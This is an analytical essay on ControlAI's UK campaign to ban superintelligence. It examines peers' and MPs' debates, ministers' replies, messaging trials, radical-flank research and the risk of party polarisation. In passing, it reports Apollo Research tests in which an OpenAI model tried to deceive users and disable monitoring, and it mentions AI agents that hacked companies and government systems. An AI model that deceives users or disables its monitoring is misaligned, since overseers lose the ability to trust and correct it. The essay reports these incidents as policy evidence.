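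Several peers argued from past treaties and got them slightly wrong. It took until 2009 for every country to ratify the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, but Lord Clement-Jones said that every country had signed it within two years. Hunt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Foster said that he had cited a Geneva convention on the use of chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans developing them, which makes it a much better model for a ban on developing superintelligence.

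Goldsmith came closest to explaining how a ban could work. He pointed out that the most advanced AI needs state-of-the-art chips, that making those chips requires scarce lithography machines, and that companies install the chips in huge data centres. Governments could monitor the chips, the machines and the data centres. He also asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms like those in nuclear power plants.

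### Who went beyond the briefing

Foster spoke in both Lords debates, so we can roughly compare her speeches before and after. On 8 January she didn't mention ControlAI. She discussed AI teddy bears and chatbots as well as superintelligence, and asked for the regulation Labour had promised in its manifesto. On 29 January she thanked ControlAI for its support and urged the government to acknowledge extinction risk formally and lead international efforts to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI makes the same requests, and Fairfax had made nearly the same ones on 8 January, though Foster may have thought hard about the subject in those three weeks.

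Other peers had relevant knowledge of their own. Fairfax said he had first spoken about the subject in the Lords in his twenties. On 8 January Baroness Harding proposed a body like the Warnock committee, which recommended in the 1980s that scientists should not experiment on human embryos after 14 days. At the time, scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days. Hunt and Lord Tarassenko took up her idea on 29 January. Clement-Jones then reminded them that a Lords committee on AI had recommended the same approach eight years earlier.

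Lake's understanding seems to have lasted. In a December 2025 debate, he cited tests by Apollo Research in which an OpenAI model tried to deceive users and disable monitoring, and he said a prohibition on superintelligence would have to include the United States and China. Fifteen MPs gave speeches before the minister replied, and only Lake asked for a prohibition. Eleven months later he was preparing to lead a debate of his own, and according to Davies he could now point to AI agents that had hacked companies and breached government systems. He planned to ask the government to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to lead international cooperation.

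However, Lake based his claim that superintelligence could threaten human existence within the decade on a warning from one engineer who had recently left Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio, whom he had cited the year before, would have been harder to dismiss.

lovkush, in *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, was impressed by the debate of 29 January and wrote that the peers had "done their background reading". Some clearly had. But peers who speak in a debate on superintelligence have chosen to be there, and they are probably much better informed than the average signer, who may never have said a word about it in Parliament.

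### How ministers answered

Ministers mostly replied that the government should regulate most AI "at the point of use", meaning that each sector's regulator controls how people use AI in that sector. For example, the medicines regulator deals with AI in healthcare, and the financial regulator with AI in banking. A signer would need some understanding to challenge this principle.

This is a sensible way to deal with a biased hiring program, but it doesn't help with a system that escapes human control in a laboratory before anyone has used it. Clement-Jones argued this on 29 January, saying that once a system surpasses people in every domain, "we cannot simply regulate how it is used". On 8 January he had interrupted Lord Leong, who was speaking for the government, to ask whether the policy gave developers a free pass. Leong answered that AI has many layers and that the government was still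 working out which to regulate.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister who replied in December 2025, didn't mention superintelligence or extinction. A week earlier he had told an MP in writing that people must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 29 January Baroness Lloyd described the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, but didn't say whether the government would seek a moratorium. When an MP asked about existential risk in May 2026, the minister again cited regulation at the point of use and then talked about chatbots, according to Westminster Brief, an index of parliamentary exchanges.

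A signer who knows only that experts are worried could easily accept these answers. The institute had tested more than 30 models, and the government was distributing £15 million for research on keeping AI under control, so it sounds as though someone is dealing with the problem. She needs to know why experts are worried to see that testing a model is very different from being able to control a superintelligence.

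Ministers could be vague too. In January, Leong said some experts thought artificial general intelligence, often called human-level AI, could arrive by 2030. On 3 February, he answered a question about superintelligence by saying that AI could "exceed human capabilities" by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Peers could not tell from his answer whether he meant artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, which may arrive years apart, or very close together if AI can quickly improve itself.

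### Relying on people who know more

Political scientists have a good reply to the complaint that signers are ignorant: lawmakers know little about most of what they vote on. They vote on too many subjects, such as vaccines, pensions and fighter jets, to understand each one first. For his 1973 book *Congressmen's Voting Decisions*, John Kingdon interviewed members of the US House of Representatives about particular votes and found that they relied heavily on colleagues who knew the subject and shared their general outlook.

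In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins explain when it is reasonable to rely on an adviser. A listener will follow an adviser if she believes that he knows the subject and has a reason to tell her the truth. That reason may be that he wants the same outcome as she does. If he doesn't, she can still trust him if he would suffer for lying, if she could easily check what he says, or if he has visibly given something up to say it. Those beliefs explain why she is persuaded, but to choose well she also has to be right about him.

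ControlAI meets some of these conditions. Its staff cite experts instead of asking lawmakers to trust the staff's own judgement, and some of those experts made sacrifices, such as Hinton, who left Google. Lawmakers can also check what the staff tell them. For the debate of 8 January, the House of Lords Library prepared its own briefing and the Institution of Engineering and Technology sent another. Ritchie handled her source well in that debate by telling the minister she understood from ControlAI's briefings that there was "no technical solution" in sight, and inviting him to give the government's view.

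But ControlAI wants a ban, and a campaigner can mislead people without lying to them. If a briefer left out skeptics such as LeCun, a fact-check wouldn't reveal it. None of the four peers who credited ControlAI in January mentioned experts who think superintelligence is far away. Baroness Bennett and Tarassenko did, and Tarassenko drew on conversations with researchers at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. This is only weak evidence that the briefings were one-sided, because speakers don't usually present the other side's case in a four-minute speech.

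#### When the experts disagree

A lawmaker can't simply follow the experts if the experts disagree. Tarassenko arranged four of them by how soon they expected superintelligence, with Hinton at one end, LeCun at the other, and Amodei and Hassabis between them. Experts differ at least as much about the danger. Mohamed quoted Hinton as putting the existential threat at more than 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey of researchers.

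If she defers to the field as a whole, her figure should be closer to that median. If she gives more weight to people who know safety research, who tend to be more concerned, it will probably be higher. She has no obvious way to decide which group to trust. The experts also read each other's papers, so a thousand of their opinions are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones.

Lawmakers don't need to know the exact risk. Strasburger pointed out that nobody in aviation or the nuclear industry would accept even a 1% risk of disaster. A lawmaker who takes LeCun seriously can still think there is a few per cent chance he is wrong, and that this is enough for governments to act on.

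Deferring to AI experts is less helpful when lawmakers are deciding what to do. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone an authority on whether China would keep to a treaty. Tarassenko, a professor of engineering, told peers that a moratorium would be unenforceable, while Hinton and Bengio have called for a prohibition. On this question, lawmakers should also listen to people who have inspected weapons sites or negotiated arms control agreements.

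#### An official source

Lawmakers who distrust campaigners can turn to the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Hunt quoted its December 2025 report, which included loss of control over advanced AI as a worst case. On 30 November 2026 Burnham, the prime minister, read aloud from a letter he had just received from the institute. The passage warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that how far this would go was "highly uncertain" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems (Self, *Burnham*, 2026).

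A warning from the institute is more useful to a doubtful lawmaker than one from ControlAI, because the institute isn't campaigning for a ban. But the institute relied on voluntary agreements for access to companies' models, as Tarassenko mentioned in January 2026.

### Whether fear of extinction rules out half-measures

Miotti and colleagues claim that only a fear of extinction makes people reject half-measures, and in theory this is fairly convincing. Someone who thinks AI is generally risky will welcome safety tests, incident reports and fines, but a person who thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone will notice that a company can run the tests, file the reports, pay the fines and still build one.

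The debate of 29 January suggests this is only partly true. At least eight of the ten peers who spoke before the minister described superintelligence as a grave danger, but only five wanted a moratorium or prohibition. Baroness Neville-Jones spoke of "a catastrophe for humanity" and called a moratorium highly desirable, but she thought it impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president. Lord Patel feared weapons that people could not control, but said moratoriums would not work.

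Lord Markham accepted that serious people put the risk at about 10%. He still opposed a one-sided moratorium, because he thought superintelligence would be much easier to build and hide than nuclear weapons, and he worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build it first. Hunt had proposed an international agreement, so Markham was partly arguing against something Hunt hadn't asked for. Goldsmith's point about chips and data centres would have been a good answer to Markham's other objections, but Markham was the last to speak before the minister, and nobody gave that answer.

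Camrose is a harder case for ControlAI because he had signed its statement. On 8 January he said that nobody knew what aligning AI with human goals meant in practice, which is close to the main argument for extinction risk. He then asked for an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence, better international coordination and work on rules for alignment. These are half-measures by ControlAI's standard, and he didn't ask for them out of ignorance.

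ControlAI could reply that these peers hadn't fully accepted the danger. But if settling for less than a ban is taken as proof that someone hasn't understood, no debate could count as evidence against the claim. More likely, several of them understood the danger but doubted that a ban would work. A briefing that made them more afraid would not have changed their minds, but a convincing account of how inspectors could find a secret data centre might have.

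#### What one briefing can teach

A lawmaker can easily learn in forty-five minutes that experts are worried. She may also learn why, if she asks questions and somebody corrects her mistakes. There is very little time left to discuss treaties, chips and inspections, especially when the campaigners also have to ask for her signature and her colleagues' names.

The lawmakers who spoke in the most detail had usually had more exposure to the subject than a single meeting. Ritchie mentioned briefings in the plural, Hunt said ControlAI was still supporting him, and Fairfax had been interested in AI for decades. Nobody has published a test of what ordinary signers remember six months after one meeting.

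Lawmakers can get the legal knowledge they lack from others, but so far much of it has come from ControlAI. According to Pinsent Masons, the group drafted the bill to ban superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Backbenchers commonly take drafts from campaign groups, but a supporter who got the warning, the evidence and the legal text from ControlAI has nobody independent to ask whether the bill would work.

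A better source of this knowledge is a select committee, a cross-party group of MPs that investigates a subject and takes evidence from witnesses. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) sets out ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Three of them are that the government has no statutory right of access to AI models, no adequate controls on what companies train and use internally, and no power to stop a dangerous system. A ban would have to fill these three gaps and also define superintelligence in law, which is a separate difficulty. The committee has 11 members from three parties, so MPs who dislike campaigners can ask one of them instead.

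ControlAI could find out without much effort how much its signers understand. At the end of a briefing, staff could read out the government's answer about the point of use, ask the lawmaker how she would respond, and ask her again six months later. If most signers can't answer either time, the campaign should offer them a second meeting on enforcement before asking them to support a ban. Staff should also describe LeCun's view and Markham's objection before asking for the signature. The campaign would probably get fewer signatures this way, but the lawmakers who still signed would already have heard the arguments most likely to change their minds.

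## One demand or several

A lawmaker who agrees to a briefing on extinction may care more about jobs in her constituency, or about what chatbots say to children. At the House Oversight roundtable in April 2026, most members raised worries of this kind, and only one came close to mentioning extinction. A campaigner could ask for laws on several of these worries alongside a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI has chosen to campaign only on extinction.

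A campaign has to choose which dangers to talk about and what to ask for. It can give many reasons for one demand, as when parents, artists and scientists all call for a pause in AI development. It can also use one reason, such as extinction risk, to argue for safety tests, licences and a treaty. ControlAI wants to focus on one reason and eventually make one demand, though its UK statement asks only for regulation.

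### The case for a single topic

A company could obey strict laws on deepfakes, chatbots and water use and still build superintelligence. For example, the UK extended its Online Safety Act to AI chatbots after people used Grok to make intimate images of others without their consent. That should protect many people, but it doesn't limit how capable the next model can be. Miotti and colleagues expect "weak, unfocused policies" like this whenever people dislike AI only in a general way.

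They cite the environmental movement as a warning. They think it failed to cut emissions partly because it welcomed anyone sympathetic to environmentalism, whatever their reasons. It became entangled with anti-capitalist groups and came to oppose nuclear power, carbon capture and market-based measures, all of which would have helped limit climate change.

This is plausible, but it is only one case. Cutting emissions means replacing most of the world's energy supply, which would have been hard for even the most disciplined movement. The Montreal Protocol is a better example of what focus can do, since it began with one family of chemicals and every country eventually ratified it. But manufacturers could switch to substitutes. ControlAI would presumably offer specialised AI as the substitute for superintelligence, and the companies racing to build superintelligence don't seem to think specialised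 AI is good enough.

Keeping to a single topic also makes it harder for a campaign to misjudge its progress. ControlAI's staff have numerical targets, and it is probably easier to find lawmakers who will speak about job losses than about extinction. If both counted towards the targets, the total could rise every month while nobody mentioned superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues therefore treat any time their staff spend promoting topics such as job loss, AI ethics or autonomous weapons as a failure.

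Under this rule, a speech about extinction would count, but a lawmaker's fight for limits on AI training because she feared for her constituents' jobs would not, even though it could do more to prevent superintelligence.

### The deepfake campaign

ControlAI used to work on more than one topic. Between October 2023 and the middle of 2024 it ran three successive campaigns, including one against deepfakes, which are AI-generated voices, images or videos of real people made without their consent. It asked lawmakers to sign a statement that said "Deepfakes must be banned" and called for legal liability for those who produce deepfake technology and those who share the results.

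The deepfakes campaign did well by the measures ControlAI uses now. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports 64 supporters in the UK's legislatures, a supportive motion in the Scottish Parliament, draft bills for the UK and the US, and a coalition of organisations mostly from outside the field of AI risk. About 40 of the supporters were MPs at the time. Roughly 46 MPs had backed the extinction statement by May 2026, after about a year and a half of work. So the deepfakes campaign seems to have attracted MPs at least as quickly as the extinction campaign.

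Some lawmakers appear in both campaigns. Ben Lake, John McDonnell and Lord Browne supported the ban on deepfakes and later signed the extinction statement. The deepfake list also includes Alex Sobel, who introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, and Lord Fairfax and Baroness Foster, who both credited ControlAI in the Lords debates of January 2026.

This complicates lgonza's account, in which ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts. That may have been true in 2023, but by late 2024 dozens of lawmakers had already signed its statement on deepfakes. The overlap doesn't prove that signing the deepfake statement led anyone to sign the one on extinction, because lawmakers interested in AI will tend to sign both, and Fairfax had cared about the subject for decades. ControlAI could learn more by comparing how often lawmakers who signed the deepfake statement later signed the extinction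 statement with how often similar lawmakers who hadn't signed the first did so.

#### Criticism of the campaign

During Alfour's online exchange with critics in early 2026, one critic called ControlAI's deepfake campaign misleading. He thought it exaggerated the problem, picked out the most alarming statistics and offered no real arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and really wanted to slow down AI.

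The complaint about statistics has some merit. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) says deepfake sexual content grew by more than 400% from 2022 to 2023, and deepfake fraud by 3,000%. A 3,000% increase means 31 times as much fraud, but a reader can't tell from the percentage whether cases rose from ten to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000.

Alfour answered that a public campaign page has to be short and that the full arguments were in a longer report. Miotti and colleagues say that the campaign was sincere, that they are proud of it, and that they still want laws against deepfakes. They dropped the campaign because they came to think they should work only on extinction.

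A group that worries mainly about extinction but campaigns on something else has a problem, because outsiders can't check its motives. A lawmaker who signs a statement about deepfakes and later discovers that the campaigners wanted to stop advanced AI all along may feel used. Campaigners can avoid this by talking about extinction from the start, or by telling her at the first meeting that deepfakes are the smaller of their two worries.

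### Which dangers move the public to act

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, published a trial that provides the best evidence against ControlAI's choice of topic. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an earlier proposal on the funding site Manifund, its researchers wanted to know why majorities tell pollsters they are worried about AI but few people join a campaign or go to a protest. They planned to give participants texts about different harms, then measure both what participants said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

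The trial covered 3,467 British adults and eleven harms. The researchers registered the design in advance and assigned the texts at random, so differences between the groups should come from the texts. They then combined the results into an index of how well each harm moved people to act:

| Harm | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
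| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction ranked last of the eleven harms. The scores are useful for comparing them, but they aren't percentages of people who acted. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so as a group they were not hard to persuade to act.

Small gaps in the ranking could easily be due to chance. If the eleven groups were equal in size, each had about 315 people. If a quarter of a typical group signed the petition, two groups would have to differ by about seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The gap between first and last place is much more likely to be real than the order of two harms in the middle.

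*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), a message test with 1,063 respondents, also found that existential risk moved people least, in every demographic group. But its strongest themes were jobs and children, while job loss was only middling in the British trial. Campaigners can be fairly confident that extinction is a weak theme for the general public, but less confident about which theme is strongest.

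#### Why extinction came last

Participants in the British trial were more likely to act if they felt angry, thought the harm was close to them, or were concerned for other people. Anxiety and fatalism did not predict action. When a data centre drives up a town's electricity bills, residents have someone to be angry with and a planning meeting to attend. A warning about superintelligence is more likely to leave people anxious and unsure what to do.

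The ranking should interest ControlAI less than the finding that people who read about AI in warfare became more worried about extinction than people who read about extinction itself. Perhaps the warfare text gave readers a concrete picture of how machines could kill many people, while the extinction text gave only the conclusion. If so, a campaign about extinction could do better by explaining how AI might cause it.

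Concrete claims also work for opponents of a ban. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a consultancy's guide to winning public support for AI in Britain, reports that claims about shorter waiting times and other practical improvements in the health service persuaded people more than dramatic visions of a transformed society. A campaign for a ban will therefore have to answer the charge that it is making patients wait longer for treatment.

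#### What surveys miss

People are poor judges of what will get them to act. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment in which researchers and Extinction Rebellion UK showed different advertisements for local climate events to more than 350,000 Facebook users. What worked was the opposite of what people had said would motivate them. The British trial used a real petition, so its results are more trustworthy than answers about intentions, but signing takes only a few seconds. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) found that none of the messages tested on Americans increased donations to environmental causes.

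A trial on ordinary adults also measures the average response, and a campaign may need only an unusual minority to respond. Miotti and colleagues report that more than 30,000 people have used ControlAI's tools to send over 200,000 messages to lawmakers about extinction. Its material had about 200 million views, so very roughly one person wrote for every 6,700 views. Even so, 30,000 people is enough for lawmakers to notice, especially if some of them write several times. Nobody knows how many would have written if the same adverts had been about jobs.

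If the index did measure how many people each theme recruits, environmental harms would bring in 100 people for every 14 who respond to extinction. If all 14 supported a ban on superintelligence, the environmental theme would be better for ControlAI only if more than 14 of its 100 recruits also did. Many of them might want only a law on water use.

#### Whether the result applies to lawmakers

Lawmakers differ from the people in the trial in ways that should help ControlAI. An ordinary person can do very little about superintelligence, so she can reasonably spend an evening on the data centre down the road instead. A lawmaker can question a minister or propose an amendment. If extinction scored badly because people felt powerless, it should score better with lawmakers. Lawmakers also get a 45-minute conversation and can ask questions, whereas the participants only had something to read.

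About half of newly briefed lawmakers signed the UK statement, which rules out that lawmakers are indifferent to extinction risk. It doesn't show that extinction works better than another topic would, because ControlAI has never asked a randomly chosen half of them to sign a statement about something else. The deepfake campaign suggests that they would have signed such a statement too.

The trial matters more for later stages of the strategy. ControlAI has collected its UK signatures without much public pressure, but its plan also requires superintelligence to become a leading public issue in several major countries, and briefings alone won't achieve that. If extinction is the worst theme for getting the public to act, building that public pressure will be slower or more expensive than the success with lawmakers suggests.

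### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think campaigners who talk about extinction do damage even if they fail. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee did accept that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. The paper also asks whose livelihoods are overlooked when wealthy countries treat extinction as the most important risk.

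*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim on the public in 2024. The 10,800 participants were mostly in the United States, with some in the UK. Each read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

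The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised it by 0.18 points on the same scale.

In the second study, the existential headlines did seem to distract people from immediate harms. Those who read them rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so they could expect a few striking results by chance, and this one fell just short of significance after they corrected for the number of hypotheses. In the third and largest study, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have arisen by chance.

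Nobody else seems to have repeated these experiments, though the third was partly a replication of the first two. The experiments show what happens just after someone reads a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. But they are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry about AI, so that more concern about extinction leaves less for everything else.

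Parliaments do have limited time. A committee can hold only so many hearings, and a minister who spends a summit on loss of control can't use that time to discuss biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

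*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes the institutional version, which assumes in part that talk of extinction increases hype about AI and investment in it. The paper suggests that causation more likely runs the other way, since ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in investment, someone would still have to show that the investment drew attention away from present harms. Companies also don't seem keen to discuss one kind of harm in order to hide the other, since OpenAI's agreements, according to the paper, restricted discussion of all harms.

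The critic looked up five MPs on ControlAI's list and found more of them talking about present harms than about superintelligence, so he saw little sign that the campaign had distracted them from present harms. Five MPs are too few to prove much. A proper test would use Parliament's published questions to check whether signers ask about present harms less often after they sign than before, compared with similar MPs who never signed.

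### The case for smaller steps

Many people who fear extinction would still rather ask for modest measures, such as more money for the AI Security Institute, better evaluations (tests of what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended), and laws that require companies to disclose their safety plans. The critic who searched for the five MPs told Alfour that it was still an open question whether asking for such measures or campaigning for a moratorium would work better.

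Without organizations that evaluate AI models, campaigners would have fewer facts to show lawmakers and would depend more on predictions. When Lake spoke about the dangers of superintelligence, he relied heavily on experiments by one such evaluator, Apollo Research. The prime minister's warning in November 2026 also drew on a letter from the AI Security Institute.

Some US states have enacted smaller measures but not a ban. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the leading AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York enacted its own law that December, and in July 2026 Illinois enacted one that also requires yearly independent audits.

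Narrow pressure on companies also works sometimes. Waging Nonviolence (2025) recounts how Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI with drones, after its employees protested, but calls such victories scattered and local.

People who want to start with concrete harms can also point to Molly Russell, a British teenager whose death a coroner attributed partly to "the negative effects of online content". Her father's campaign began with harmful posts on Instagram and eventually led to the Online Safety Act, which regulates how platforms run their services. Ministers have been adding to the Act since. A law about AI companions for children could similarly create a regulator whose powers later grow to cover the most advanced models.

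Laws that start narrow could also stay that way. The Online Safety Act grew from harmful posts to other online harms, but all of them reach people through products they use. Superintelligence could be dangerous while it is still inside the company that built it, where a regulator of consumer products might never look. Miotti and colleagues have good reason to worry that a lawmaker who has just voted for audits will consider AI dealt with. Nobody has measured how often this happens, although surveying Illinois lawmakers before and after the state passed its law would have been a start.

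#### Some small steps are larger than others

One useful test of a measure is whether it would help someone enforce a ban. A legal right for inspectors to enter laboratories, a register of large data centres or a power to halt training runs would all help. A duty to publish a safety policy would help less, because a company can write the policy and carry on as before.

A strict enough testing rule could work as a ban. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports a late-2025 poll of 1,928 British adults in which 89% wanted companies to prove that their AI products are safe before release, even if that slowed progress. Nobody knows how to prove that a superintelligence would be safe, so if the rule covered building and testing as well as selling, a company could not lawfully build one. Many of the 89% were probably thinking of chatbots and medical software, so campaigners shouldn't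 count them as supporters of a ban. But campaigners could ask for a rule that most people already like and that would stop superintelligence if the government enforced it honestly.

ControlAI supports several measures of this kind, including the licences in its Direct Institutional Plan, and it helped with the amendment on emergency powers over AI. Alfour mainly objects to organisations that privately fear extinction and work on evaluations or transparency without telling lawmakers why. His criticism mostly doesn't apply to evaluators who say openly that they are worried about extinction, though he would still prefer them to brief lawmakers.

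### Whether a radical demand helps moderate ones

A campaign for a ban on superintelligence might make smaller steps easier to pass, even if it never wins the ban. Lawmakers who have just heard a demand for a ban may find mandatory testing reasonable by comparison. Social scientists call this a positive radical-flank effect, where the radical flank is the more extreme part of a movement. The effect can also be negative, if people decide that everyone who worries about AI is an extremist.

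*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. In two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change, people read about a moderate group and a second group that did or did not have a radical agenda and did or did not use radical tactics, such as destroying property. Participants supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

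That weakens the hope that demanding a ban will make testing rules look moderate. ControlAI pursues a radical agenda through very mild tactics, sending polite emails and holding meetings. In those experiments, that combination did not help moderate groups. But the participants were members of the public reading about strangers, and lawmakers who negotiate for a living may pay more attention to what each group is asking for.

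*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* compared 2,573 British adults who were each shown one of 100 real news articles about disruptive protests with 649 who read none. The articles made environmental issues more salient, and most of their other effects were also positive. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal rights protests could turn people against the cause in the short term, although later research by the same group suggests that the backlash fades. Neither study provides much evidence about the effect of demanding a ban in a committee room.

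British politics offers only a rough test of whether demanding a ban makes regulation look moderate. The government turned down a ban in September 2026 and had still not introduced the binding regulation that Labour had promised, so any such effect wasn't large enough to produce a bill. Things might have been worse without the campaign, but that can't be tested.

A radical-flank effect also needs two groups, because moderates look moderate only next to someone more radical. If one organisation asks for both a ban and transparency, lawmakers will probably listen to whichever request is easier to grant. If a positive effect did exist, ControlAI would have helped the groups that want testing rules without getting any closer to a ban, unless those rules were strict enough to stop superintelligence.

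### When each approach does better

ControlAI's approach suits briefings, which are too short to cover deepfakes and jobs without leaving out part of the case on extinction. It also suits a campaign with a small staff in a country where other groups already work on present harms. If nobody else talks to lawmakers about extinction, the first organisation working on superintelligence adds more than a fourth working on deepfakes.

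A wider platform works better when a campaign needs many people to write letters, turn up or change their votes, or when lawmakers refuse a first meeting. If an MP has ignored five emails about extinction but would happily talk about AI and children, a campaigner loses little by starting with that topic, as long as she says in the same meeting that extinction worries her more.

The campaign's other topics should be ones that a ban would help with. A worker who fears that AI will take her job has a direct interest in stopping superintelligence, which by definition would outdo her at nearly everything. Someone who fears AI in warfare also has a direct interest, and that theme raised concern about extinction in the British trial. A victim of deepfakes has much less to gain, because a ban on superintelligence wouldn't remove the software that harmed her, and if she joins the campaign she may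 leave when she realizes this.

A group that doesn't want to widen its own message can work with groups that have different ones. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug and Mad Youth Organise. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), written by a volunteer who came as a mother and a creative worker, puts the crowd in the thousands and describes the shared demand as a pause. Another estimate was about 300, so the march may not show that coalitions draw large crowds. But people who came for different reasons could still ask for one thing, which is harder for a government to satisfy with a law about chatbots.

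The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, would go further. Its *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* quotes someone who wants AI to matter to the public as something that affects "people's material lives". If ControlAI allied with groups concerned about wages or electricity bills, those groups might accept a good deal on their own issues and stop campaigning. ControlAI could guard against this by agreeing with them in advance which demand the coalition will not trade away.

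ControlAI could also test the choice on its mailing list of 180,000 people. It could send its usual appeal about extinction to a random half of the list, and an appeal that begins with jobs or warfare and then explains superintelligence to the other half. Both would ask people to write to their lawmakers in support of a ban. If the second appeal produced more letters, ControlAI would still need to read a sample to see whether they asked for a ban on superintelligence or for something a government could grant while companies kept building it. The people on the list signed up because of extinction, so ControlAI should repeat the test on people outside the list before changing its adverts.

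## Party division and organised opposition

If ControlAI allied with trade unions or environmental groups, it would probably gain letter-writers on the left and lose some goodwill on the right. Its list of signers could also reduce goodwill on the right, because a Conservative voter who first hears about superintelligence from a Labour MP may conclude that it is a Labour concern. A Conservative MP who expects this reaction has a reason not to sign.

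Political scientists call a politician's known position a party cue when voters use it as a shortcut to forming an opinion. Voters tend to move towards positions their own party's politicians take. Backlash happens when they also move away from a position because the other party's politicians have taken it.

Lawmakers may do the same. Suppose a Conservative MP will sign only if the number of Conservative signers minus a tenth of the number of Labour signers is at least 1. With 3 Conservatives and 25 Labour MPs on the list, the result is 0.5, so she declines. One more Conservative would raise it to 1.5, and she would sign. Ten more Labour MPs would instead lower it to −0.5. The weight of one tenth is invented, but if Labour signatures deter her at all, a campaign that recruits whichever MPs are easiest to persuade can lose Conservatives it will need later.

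### Evidence from climate politics

The best evidence on backlash comes from the United States, where Republican voters have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested whether politicians had helped to cause this. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a yearly measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014 and a quarterly one from 2001. They then used software to analyse news coverage from the same period, including its party cues.

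Changes in climate scepticism, including among Republican voters, correlated with cues from leading politicians, especially Democrats. Democrats who campaigned for climate action may therefore have helped turn Republicans against it.

Polls and news coverage alone can't establish that party cues changed opinions, because Democrats probably talk most about the climate when a climate bill is before Congress, and Republicans might dislike the bill whoever proposed it. So Merkley and Stecula also tested the cues in an experiment with 3,000 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The experiment strengthens the case that the cues did change opinions, although people who take surveys for money aren't typical voters.

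*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares two subjects on which many American conservatives reject a scientific consensus. Conservatives' exposure to the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it did not predict their doubts about evolution. Tesler concluded that conservatives doubt global warming largely because of what politicians and other prominent people say about it. Views on evolution usually come from religion, which people learn long before they follow politics. Few voters have a settled view of superintelligence, so public opinion on it is probably more like opinion on climate change than on evolution.

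One news story won't do much harm, however. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, objected that most experiments use artificial cues that are hard to miss, whereas real articles mention parties vaguely and contain more information about the policy. He tested cues as they appeared in 70 real articles and found that most people barely changed their views. This is compatible with the climate results if small effects add up over decades of coverage. A campaign therefore has little reason to worry about one Labour MP's speech on extinction, but it would have reason to worry if only Labour MPs were still giving such speeches in five years.

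British climate politics shows that agreement between parties can last for years and still break down. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously in 2008. From 2021, according to lgonza, a group of Conservative MPs organised open letters against net zero policies, and about 50 people signed over three years. The group had no paid staff, but it could draw on the case against climate policy that the Global Warming Policy Foundation had spent 13 years building.

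#### The missing experiment on AI

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies which party endorses an AI law. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about their knowledge of AI, the economic effects they expected from it and what they wanted governments to do. They also recorded who signed real petitions on Change.org. Most respondents knew little about AI and were pessimistic. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, states the main result, which suggests that a party fight over AI would leave a campaign with fewer active supporters. But the survey was about jobs and the economy, and people may react differently to a warning about extinction.

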